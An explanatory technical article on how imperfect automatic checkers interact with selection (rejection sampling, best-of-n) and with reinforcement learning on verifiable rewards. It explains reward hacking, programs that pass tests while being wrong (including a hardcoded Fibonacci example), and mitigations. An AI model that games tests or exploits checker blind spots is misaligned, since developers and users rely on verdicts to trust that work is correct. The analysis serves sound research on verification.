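# Fixed and adaptive generators under a fixed checker: selecting outputs versus training on the verdicts

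## What are the two cases, and what stays fixed in each?

Developers who use language models for programming or mathematics often pair the model with separate software that automatically passes or fails each answer. They can keep the answers that pass and discard the rest, leaving the model unchanged. Or they can train the model on the results so that it produces passing answers more often. The second practice is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most open reasoning models now go through it. Automatic checks are imperfect, so both practices let some wrong answers through, but the wrong answers may differ even when the check is the same.

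### Programs and a test suite

The generator is the system that proposes outputs; papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy. The checker, which many papers call the verifier, passes, fails or scores each output, and its result on one output is a verdict. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish between software that compares a final answer with an answer key, software that runs a program against tests, and language models acting as judges.

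Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a very small checker that runs programs. The task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check that the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, and 55 for input 10. A program that passes all three earns a 1, and any other program earns a 0. Lambert's sample solution is correct and passes. A function that returned 0 for 0, 1 for 1, and 55 for everything else would also pass, even though it would be wrong on every input outside the tests.

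An output like this, which passes the checker but is wrong, is an accepted error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the same term and calls such outputs hacks for short. An output's true score is how good it is by the standard that the checker stands in for. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) treats the true score as the verdict of a hypothetical perfect checker, one that would usually be impractical to run or that nobody knows how to build. Someone has to choose the standard. Gupta and Joshi point out that if a designer cares about valid reasoning as well as the final answer, a right answer reached through flawed steps is itself a false positive. For programs, the true score can simply be 1 if the program does what the task asks on every permitted input, and 0 otherwise.

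For example, a model might write programs for many tasks, each with its own test suite. Its outputs fall into three kinds, and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Kind of program | Share of outputs | Chance of passing the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 95% |
| Error A | 60% | 2% |
| Error B | 10% | 30% |

Error A could be a mistake in the main calculation, which almost any test exposes. Error B could be a failure on an unusual input, such as an empty list or a negative number, which a suite exposes only if it includes that input. A blind spot is a kind of wrong output that the checker systematically accepts. Blind spots come in degrees, and this suite accepts error B fifteen times as often as error A but still rejects most programs of both kinds. It also rejects one correct program in twenty, which is a false negative.

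### Do later outputs depend on earlier verdicts?

That question separates the two cases. If the answer is no, the generator is fixed. If the answer is yes, it is adaptive.

Rejection sampling draws programs from a fixed generator, tests each one, and delivers the first that passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) analyses this loop with unit tests as the checker. A failing verdict causes another draw but doesn't affect what that draw contains, so on any given task the tenth program is exactly as likely to have error B as the first. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, keeps the generator fixed by starting every attempt from the same prompt and settings, with no access to the other attempts.

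Best-of-n also leaves the generator unchanged, as Lambert stresses. It draws n programs, scores them all, and delivers the one with the highest score, which is how Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) define it. It suits a checker that gives graded scores, such as the fraction of tests passed. When the checker only returns pass or fail, many programs tie. If all of them fail, best-of-n still delivers one, whereas rejection sampling never delivers a failing program.

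Here, "rejection sampling" means drawing outputs until one passes, with no fine-tuning afterwards. In writing about language-model training, the term commonly refers to a longer procedure, which Lambert sets out: generate many outputs, keep the ones that score best, and then fine-tune the model on those. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights based on the verdicts, so the generator in that procedure is adaptive.

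Verdicts usually affect later outputs through weight updates, but a model that reads its failed tests and tries again is also adaptive, even though its weights don't change.

### How training on verdicts works

Reinforcement learning on verdicts repeats a short cycle. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe it for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm:

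1. Sample a group of outputs from the current model for the same task.
2. Run the checker on each, which gives a reward r, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group: subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. Change the model's weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

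Suppose the model writes eight programs for one task and three of them pass, two correct ones and one with error B. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Each passing program then has an advantage of about +1.29, and each failing program about −0.77. The program with error B gets the same +1.29 as the two correct ones, because nothing in the calculation refers to the true score. (Had all eight passed, or all eight failed, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update.)

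The fourth step works through the model's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every output it could write, and calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the weights so that a particular output becomes more probable. The update adds up these directions over the group, each multiplied by its advantage:

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A · ∇ log π(y)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, G for the number of outputs in the group, A for the advantage of output y, and π(y) for the probability that the model gives it. As Lambert explains, a positive A makes the sampled output more likely, and a negative A makes it less likely. The updated model then generates the next group. A run can revisit the same tasks hundreds or thousands of times.

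Because all outputs share one set of weights, an update made on one program also shifts the probability of similar programs. It therefore makes sense to track kinds of output through training instead of single outputs. Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection and borrow an equation from evolutionary theory. In its general form, the share p of a kind changes at the rate p · (f − f̄), where f is that kind's average score and f̄ is the average over everything the model currently writes. A kind's share grows when its score is above the average and shrinks when it is below. The average moves as the mix changes, so a kind can grow early in training and shrink later, or the reverse.

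The checker does not change during training, so a given program faces the same tests on the last day as on the first. Moya and colleagues treat the correct outputs that the checker accepts and the wrong outputs that it accepts as two constant sets, and say that the model learns only how often to sample from each. Training raises the total probability of sampling from either set, and correct programs and accepted errors count equally towards that total.

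The checker's error *rate* can change even when the checker doesn't, because it is an average over the programs the generator writes. In the running example, 70% of programs are wrong, and the suite accepts 6% of those because most of them have error A. If all the generator's mistakes were error B instead, the same suite would accept 30% of its wrong programs. With a fixed generator, a developer can measure the rate once, on a large enough sample, and rely on it as long as the tasks stay similar. With an adaptive generator, the measurement applies to the model that wrote the sample, and training may have changed the model considerably since then.

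### Random and systematic errors

Whether the rate can move in this way depends on the source of the checker's mistakes. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, not on the task or any other feature of the output. For example, a checker that flipped a coin to judge each wrong program would make random errors. An error is systematic if its probability does depend on such features, such as a keyword in the text or an answer that is close to the right one.

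Flaky tests are the usual source of randomness in software. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) defines them as tests that give inconsistent results on repeated runs of the same code. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), on training agents for software engineering, traces the inconsistency to timing, test order, random seeds and network state. If a network fault turns a fail into a pass equally often for every wrong program, then no way of writing a wrong program makes the fault more likely, so the generator has nothing to learn from it.

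However, a verdict that varies from run to run is not always random in this sense. *Large Language Monkeys* describes two tasks that involve Python sets, which have no guaranteed order. Programs that sort the items pass reliably, while some that don't sort them pass only when the items happen to come out in the right order. A program's chance of passing therefore depends on how it is written, and a generator could learn to sort the items.

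By this definition, the checker's errors in the running example are already systematic. A checker with purely random errors would accept errors A and B equally often, since both are wrong. This checker accepts A 2% of the time and B 30% of the time, so a generator that learns can gain by making error B instead of error A.

The 30% could mean that every program with error B has the same 30% chance of passing, in which case the generator can write more of them but can't make them pass more often. It could also be an average over programs with different chances of passing. Suppose the test suites nearly always include an empty list and hardly ever a negative number. Then programs that break on empty lists nearly always fail, programs that break on negative numbers nearly always pass, and a generator that shifts from the first fault to the second raises the pass rate of error B far above 30%.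 This difference matters a lot for training but not for selection from a fixed generator, where the same share of programs with error B passes either way. The 30% figure alone doesn't show which explanation is true.

The generator may also be unable to trigger a systematic error. If the model never writes the kind of program that the checker wrongly accepts, training can't reward such programs. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive "exploitable" only if the generator can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

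### The claim in two parts

The distinction between the two cases matters because of the claim that selection only reweights a generator's existing errors, while training on the verdicts can produce failures fitted to the checker's blind spots, including ones the original generator almost never made. Selection is limited in this way because every program that rejection sampling delivers is one the generator would have written anyway, and the filter changes only the proportions.

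An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, illustrates the first part with an example. Alice wants to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French, and her test is whether a person can translate one particular sentence. She stands on a street corner and tests passers-by until one succeeds. That person does speak French, because knowing the language is by far the most common reason a passer-by could translate the sentence. The test is poor, but it works because it didn't affect who was on the street. If she coached each passer-by until one of them got the sentence right, she would probably end up with somebody who knew only that sentence of French.

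Both parts need qualifying. Reweighting has no built-in limit, and best-of-n over a very large pool can turn an error that is rare in the pool into the usual winner if the checker happens to score that error highest. The second part depends on what "produce" means. In the model of training that Rad and colleagues analyse, a kind of output with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because the generator never samples it and the checker never rewards it. Gui and colleagues place best-of-n and trained models in one mathematical family, as different reweightings of the same original distribution. On that description, a learned failure is one that was already possible but very rare, and selecting and training differ in how far the weights move and what determines the direction.

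## What can a fixed checker do with a fixed pool of candidates?

One formula describes everything a pass/fail filter does to a fixed generator. The filter multiplies the probability of each output by that output's chance of passing, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one again:

P(y | pass) = π(y) · c(y) / s

Here π(y) is the probability that the generator writes output y, c(y) is the probability that the checker accepts it, and s is the overall pass rate, the sum of π(y) · c(y) over all possible outputs. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) start their analysis of rejection sampling from the same formula, with c(y) always 0 or 1.

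An output with π(y) = 0 therefore stays at zero. Rare outputs can become more common, but since c(y) is at most 1, no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/s, which is also the average number of draws it takes to get a pass. For example, a filter that needs three draws on average can at most triple the probability of any error.

### The running example after filtering

| Kind of program | Share of all outputs | Chance of passing | Written and accepted | Share of accepted outputs |
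|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 95% | 28.5% | 87.2% |
| Error A | 60% | 2% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Error B | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 9.2% |

About 32.7% of programs pass, and the error share q among them is about 12.8%, compared with 70% before filtering. Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing programs with error A. Error B falls only from 10% of outputs to 9.2%, because programs with it pass at close to the average rate.

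Error B makes up 14% of all errors before filtering and 71% of accepted errors afterwards. Someone who read only the accepted errors might conclude that the filter had caused a problem with error B, even though error B is slightly rarer than before. Stroebl and colleagues read ten accepted errors from real models and found several that fit the description of error B. One program failed on an empty list. Another wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

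The improvement depends on how much more often the checker passes correct outputs than wrong ones. Suppose p is the share of outputs that are correct, T is the share of correct outputs that pass, F is the share of wrong outputs that pass, and s is the share of all outputs that pass. Filtering raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(T − F)/s. If T and F are equal, the gain is zero, however many outputs the checker rejects. In the example, T is 95% and F is 6%, so the gain is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.89 / 0.327, or about 57 percentage points. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive an equivalent result, stated as the shortfall from a perfect sampler.

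### Why more samples stop helping

On any one task, drawing more programs doesn't change the mix among those that pass. It only makes it more likely that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct output after N draws:

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that a single sample is both correct and accepted, and s is again the chance that it is accepted. The first factor is the chance that an accepted sample is correct, and the second is the chance that at least one of the N samples is accepted. The formula holds when samples on a task are independent and a task with no accepted sample counts as a failure.

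If every task has the rates in the running example, a is 0.285 and s is 0.327:

| Draws allowed | Delivers a correct program | Delivers a wrong program | Delivers nothing | Pool contains a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 4.2% | 67.3% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 8.9% | 30.5% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 85.5% | 12.6% | 1.9% | 97.2% |
| No limit | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0% | 100% |

The ceiling is a/s, the precision of the checker on this generator's outputs. After ten draws, the developer is so close to it that a thousand more would add less than two percentage points. Better tests would help more, because halving the number of wrong programs the suite accepts would raise the ceiling to 93%.

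The ceiling is hard to see from the first few draws, because success more than doubles between one draw and three. Iyengar compares the checker with one that rejects the same correct outputs but passes no wrong ones, and proves that the loss after N draws is at most N times the rate at which wrong outputs pass. The loss is therefore small when N is small.

Iyengar reanalyzed samples released with *Large Language Monkeys*, which included up to 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, at each of 128 competition problems from MATH. At least one attempt was correct for 98% of the problems, but majority voting, which delivers the most common answer, stayed near 43% correct. Majority voting isn't quite a pass/fail filter, since its verdict on one answer depends on the other answers in the pool, but it has a similar limit. With thousands of samples, the vote settles on the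 answer the model gives most often, and that answer was wrong on more than half of these problems.

The ceiling also limits how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's *accepted* attempts are, no amount of sampling will let the weak model match the strong one. Stroebl and colleagues tested this in 2024 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original benchmark tests as the checker and a much larger hidden suite to measure the true score. For several models, accepted attempts were correct less often than first attempts by GPT-4o, then a leading model. These models are now old, but the argument applies to any pair with those rates.

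In both studies that used real test suites, a minority of tasks accounted for most of the checking errors. Stroebl and colleagues trace the errors largely to tasks with poor tests. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the error share

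The error share stays constant on one task as the number of draws grows, but it can rise across a collection of tasks. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on half the tasks and never right on the other half. The suite accepts 95% of correct programs and 6% of wrong ones on both halves. Averaged over all tasks, these rates are the same as before, and one draw per task gives the same error share of 12.8%.

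With up to ten draws per task, almost every easy task ends with an accepted program, and 96% of those programs are correct. But 46% of the hard tasks now end with an accepted program, and all of those are wrong. The share of delivered programs that are wrong rises to 34%, and it would reach 52% with no limit on draws.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this rise on HumanEval+, where tasks tended to be either very easy or very hard for a given model. They then asked how many draws a developer should allow if each wrong program does harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even though the calculation ignored the cost of computation. When the harm was large enough, the best limit was zero. The best limit is finite because the tasks still unsolved after several draws are mostly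 the hard ones. If all tasks were alike, another draw would be worthwhile either every time or never.

Differences in difficulty also explain why generating a correct candidate takes more attempts than average accuracy suggests. In Iyengar's MATH data, the model solved a problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

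### Raising the bar

Some checkers return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for passing. A higher threshold usually rejects more wrong outputs, but also rejects more correct ones and requires more draws. Plotting T, the share of correct outputs that pass, against F, the share of wrong outputs that pass, at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given question, the accuracy of rejection sampling depends only on this curve and the generator's initial accuracy.

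As the threshold approaches its strictest setting, both T and F usually shrink towards zero, and what matters is the ratio between them. If that ratio approaches m, which is the slope of the curve at its starting point, accuracy approaches

m·p / (m·p + 1 − p)

When p is 30%, the ceiling is 81% with a slope of 10 and 98% with a slope of 100. The same ceiling applies to best-of-n.

A developer can't infer this slope from results at lenient thresholds. Two checkers may reject obviously bad answers equally well, and so perform identically when few draws are needed, but rank the top answers differently. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy is observed up to a given budget, accuracy at larger budgets could still fall to zero or reach 100%. If the curve bends only one way, so that stricter thresholds never do worse, accuracy can't fall, but it could still either stop improving or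 reach 100%.

Their experiments show a milder version of this. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a small model wrote the answers and two larger models of different sizes scored them. Both scorers produced the same accuracy with few samples, but noticeably different accuracy with more. A trial with few samples is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker will perform when selecting from many.

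### Asking again, or asking several judges

Another option is to check each output more than once, which helps only if the checker's mistakes vary between runs. Suppose every program's verdict varied independently from run to run, and each program with error B had a 30% chance of passing each time. Requiring two passes would cut error B's pass rate to 9% and the overall error share from 12.8% to 3.3%. But if 30% of the programs with error B always pass and the rest always fail, a second run will give the same verdicts as the first.

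Language models acting as judges tend to fall between these extremes, because different judges often make mistakes on the same items. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a standard approximation gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families. Nine such judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the most common label among 100 people counted as correct. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even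 when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each picked the better of two responses more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5. However, on the same 400 pairs, the majority vote of those ten was right only 60% of the time, against 93% for the three stronger models. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate the judges are as well as their effective number, which measures how much new evidence each extra judge adds.

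Iyengar studied how this affects selection, using verdicts from eight judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a judge picked at random, and Iyengar compared a single call with a majority vote of nine. A majority vote makes the more common verdict on an answer even more likely. If the calls on an answer are independent, a wrong answer that passes one call 20% of the time would pass the vote 2% of the time, and one that passes a call 80% of the time would pass the vote 98% of the time.

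On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Nine calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the chance of delivering a correct answer barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 percentage points. Extra calls raise or lower the ceiling depending on whether they raise or lower the ratio T/F. Correlated errors weaken the case for more judges, but they don't rule out using more on every task.

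### A stronger generator that never saw the checker

Suppose the developer keeps the test suite but switches to a better generator that was trained without it. The new model writes correct programs 90% of the time. It no longer makes error A, so the other 10% of its programs all have error B, and the suite accepts 30% of its wrong programs instead of 6%. The share of accepted programs that are wrong still falls, from 12.8% to 3.4%, because the new model writes far fewer wrong programs.

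Papers use "false positive rate" for both of these quantities. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the error share, the fraction of passing programs that are wrong, and report that it falls as models improve. Iyengar uses it for the fraction of wrong programs that pass, and reports that it rises. On HumanEval, this second rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and the ranking of 17 models by this rate almost exactly matched their ranking by accuracy. Both results can be true at once, as in the example. However, the HumanEval tests are public, and Stroebl and colleagues did not check whether any of the models had been trained on them.

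A similar pattern appears with judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 language models both as generators and as judges. Each judge reasoned about a solution and gave a verdict without seeing the answer key. To keep the comparison fair, the study measured error detection only on problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once. On mathematics, a judge based on Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend, in mathematics and in two other domains, so the drop is unlikely to be explained by the two Qwen models coming from the same developer.

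Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors, which are easy to spot. Strong models more often make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. A separate language model counted fewer surface errors in the solutions as generators improved. This supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the trend comes from surface errors.

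For checkers that return a score, Iyengar offers another explanation, that the reward models gave the stronger generator's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. With a fixed threshold, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed more often than wrong answers from the 8B version for 16 of 19 reward models. Iyengar then corrected for the higher scores by setting a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about what chance would give.

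Recalibration of this kind needs a score and some answers known to be correct. A test suite that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to move, and the verdicts that Zhou and colleagues studied don't have one either. Iyengar's experiment doesn't show whether the same shift explains the result Zhou and colleagues found.

An error rate measured on one fixed generator may be badly wrong for another. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates for checkers come from a fixed set of outputs. A checker may also start to accept more of a generator's wrong outputs during training, either because the generator has learned to exploit the checker's blind spots or because it has become more capable and stopped making the obvious mistakes. Comparing it with an equally capable generator that never trained on that checker would help to tell these explanations apart.

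## Can selection alone go badly wrong?

Selection only changes how often a fixed generator's errors appear, and for best-of-n that change has a limit. Best-of-n can only deliver an output that turns up among the n draws. If the generator writes output y with probability π(y), the chance that y turns up at all is at most n · π(y). So no output, or kind of output, becomes more than n times as likely, whatever the scores are. An error that the generator makes once in a million outputs can account for at most 64 in a million of the outputs that best-of-64 delivers, even if the checker gives it the highest score.

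Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the full distribution. Suppose no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores lower. Best-of-n delivers y if all n draws score no higher than y, unless all of them score lower:

P(y | best of n) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

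When every individual output is very unlikely, as with long texts, this is close to a simpler form that Gui and colleagues use:

P(y | best of n) ≈ n · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π(y)

Here Q(y) is the share of the generator's outputs that score lower than y. With 64 draws, the multiplier n · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ is 64 at the top of the score range, 34 at the 99th percentile and 0.08 at the 90th.

The KL divergence measures the overall shift as the average, over delivered outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each one. For the simpler form, a common formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.2 for 64 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. Many papers had quoted this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound and can be far too high when draws repeat. If a generator has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the KL divergence never exceeds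 log 2, about 0.7, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

### Rare errors with the highest scores

A factor of 64 is harmless for an error that occurs once in a million outputs, but not for one that occurs once in a hundred. The table shows what happens to a kind of error that always outscores everything else:

| Share of the generator's outputs | Share after best-of-64 | Share after best-of-1,000 |
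|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | nearly 100% |

As n grows, the selected output's accuracy approaches the checker's precision at the very top of its score range, which can be lower than the generator's average accuracy. Half of the outputs that best-of-64 selects score in the top 1.1%, and half of those that best-of-1,000 selects score in the top 0.07%.

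Suppose a scorer is informative over most of its range. At the 20th percentile of scores, 20% of outputs are correct, at the 90th percentile 90% are, and so on up to the 99th. The top 1% of scores, however, all go to wrong outputs that exploit a blind spot. Given one correct and one wrong output at random, this scorer prefers the correct one 81% of the time, so an ordinary test on pairs would make it look useful. Best-of-n accuracy is then n/(n + 1) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹:

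| Draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 64 | 51% |
| 256 | 8% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% |

The generator and the scorer are the same in every row. With few draws, the selected output usually comes from the range where the scorer works, and with many draws it nearly always comes from the blind spot. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. They also use these terms for training, although here nothing has learned to exploit the scorer.

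### Two kinds of scoring error

An imperfect scorer doesn't always produce this collapse. Suppose each output's score is its true score plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The output that best-of-64 selects has an average score of 3.3 and an average true score of 1.7. With 1,000 draws, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. On average, half of the selected output's score is error, because selection favours outputs with large positive errors, but the average true score still rises with more draws.

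The outcome changes if wrong outputs have more variable scores than correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct output and the highest-scoring wrong one. They give correct outputs normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong outputs scores with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If the two spreads are equal and correct outputs have the higher mean, accuracy tends to 100%. If wrong outputs have the larger spread, accuracy tends to zero even when their mean is lower. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

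n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This number is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, n* is about 7 when σ_w is 1.5 and about 3,000 when σ_w is 1.25. A developer who tried 100 draws would see a serious problem in the first case and probably none in the second.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score the samples released with *Large Language Monkeys*. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This combination makes the accuracy of the selected answer rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Whether accuracy rises from one sample to two depends only on whether a correct output outscores a wrong one more than half the time, while accuracy with very many samples depends only on which outputs get the top scores.

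In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that the average true score changes direction at most once as n grows. They state it for any bounded true score, which is too broad. Suppose outputs are correct if the scorer ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy rises to 61% at three draws, falls to 5% at around 45, and passes 99% by 5,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if the true score, plotted against the scorer's percentile, changes direction at most once, which includes the case of a scorer that works everywhere except at the top.

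### Falling accuracy in experiments

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, generated 20,000 answers to each question with several small language models and simulated best-of-n by resampling from them. On GSM8K, with the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model OASST scoring the answers, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the scores of the selected answers kept rising.

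The damage depended heavily on the scorer. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator and 8,192 draws, selection by OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while selection by three larger reward models raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-n in simulated robots. A fixed model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the predictions, such as noise in the positions of objects, while the robot acted in an accurate simulation.

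Over all 60 task settings, going from 1 candidate to 75 still helped slightly. Safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. Accurate predictions would have reduced violations to 4.5%. Results got worse for some groups of tasks, though. In one set of tasks near human hands, going from 30 candidates to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose that group because it showed the effect clearly, so the overall figures better indicate how common the problem was.

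Excluding every movement that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. The number of decisions that selected an unsafe movement still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted that all of these movements were safe, so no rule based on its predictions alone could have identified them as unsafe.

### How much can a guarantee promise?

Huang and colleagues give a condition for best-of-n to work well, based on the scorer's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, ε², and the generator's coverage of good outputs. The coverage coefficient C compares the generator with a target distribution that the developer would like to match. It is the average, over the target's outputs, of how many times more likely the target is to produce an output than the generator is. When answers are either right or wrong, a natural target is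 the generator with its wrong answers removed, and C is then one divided by the generator's accuracy. C is about 3.3 for a generator that is right 30% of the time and 1,000 for one that is right once in a thousand.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, with true scores between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

C/n + √(n · ε²)

The first term shrinks with more draws because a good output is more likely to turn up. The second term grows, and it follows from the cap on reweighting. If no output becomes more than n times as likely, the mean squared error on selected outputs is at most n times its value on ordinary ones, so the average gap between score and true score is at most the square root of n · ε². Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss grows at this rate. With a mean squared error of only 0.01, the second term reaches 0.8 at 64 draws.

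They prove that no method that only draws and scores outputs can guarantee a loss below about √(C · ε²). Best-of-n doesn't always reach that limit, even with the ideal n. For a fixed C, its guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. If ε is 0.01, that means a loss of roughly 0.05 instead of 0.01, again leaving out constants.

### Trusting high scores less

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, stops the reweighting from growing with n. It gives each output a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ. The developer chooses β, and the procedure sets λ so the weights average one over the generator's outputs. It samples outputs in proportion to these weights. Extra draws make the sampling more exact but don't shift it further towards the highest-scoring outputs.

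For the scorer with a blind spot in its top 1%, if scores are percentiles between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, then λ is 0.8 and the largest weight is 10. The blind spot supplies just under 10% of delivered outputs, and accuracy settles at about 84%, compared with 51% for best-of-64. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy no longer fell as n increased, but many of the differences from best-of-n were not statistically significant.

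*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a simpler method, which is to draw many outputs and deliver one at random from the top-scoring fraction 1/M. However many outputs are drawn, none becomes much more than M times as likely as it was before selection. This protects against a large n but not against a badly chosen M. In the same example, choosing from the top tenth gives 85% accuracy, but choosing from the top hundredth delivers the blind spot almost every time.

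Khalaf and colleagues hedge with soft best-of-n, which delivers each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). (This λ is not the threshold above.) A λ of zero chooses at random, and a very large λ reproduces best-of-n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting from a sample of outputs with both scores and true scores. The true scores could come from a judge that is too expensive to use on every output. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune picks the λ at which score and true score are no longer correlated among the delivered outputs, so that raising λ further does not improve the true score. In a test where the scorer was misleading only for the top 5% of outputs, this improved the average true score by 10% over best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards.

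Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on the robots. With 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% when the simulator overestimated how strongly the robot arm would respond, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% when object positions were noisy.

Yano and colleagues do without true scores by fitting two bell curves to the candidates' scores. They treat the curve with the higher average as the correct outputs, estimate n* and stop drawing there. This used fewer samples and improved accuracy on the problem sets where best-of-n accuracy would otherwise have declined. The method depends on correct outputs scoring higher on average, so it can mislead where the scorer is worst.

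### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The methods described so far limit how far selection may move the whole distribution. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this is too conservative, because it holds back unusual good answers along with unusual bad ones. Their method, caution, instead lowers the scores of individual unfamiliar answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of the generator's typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar answers, and caution subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score.

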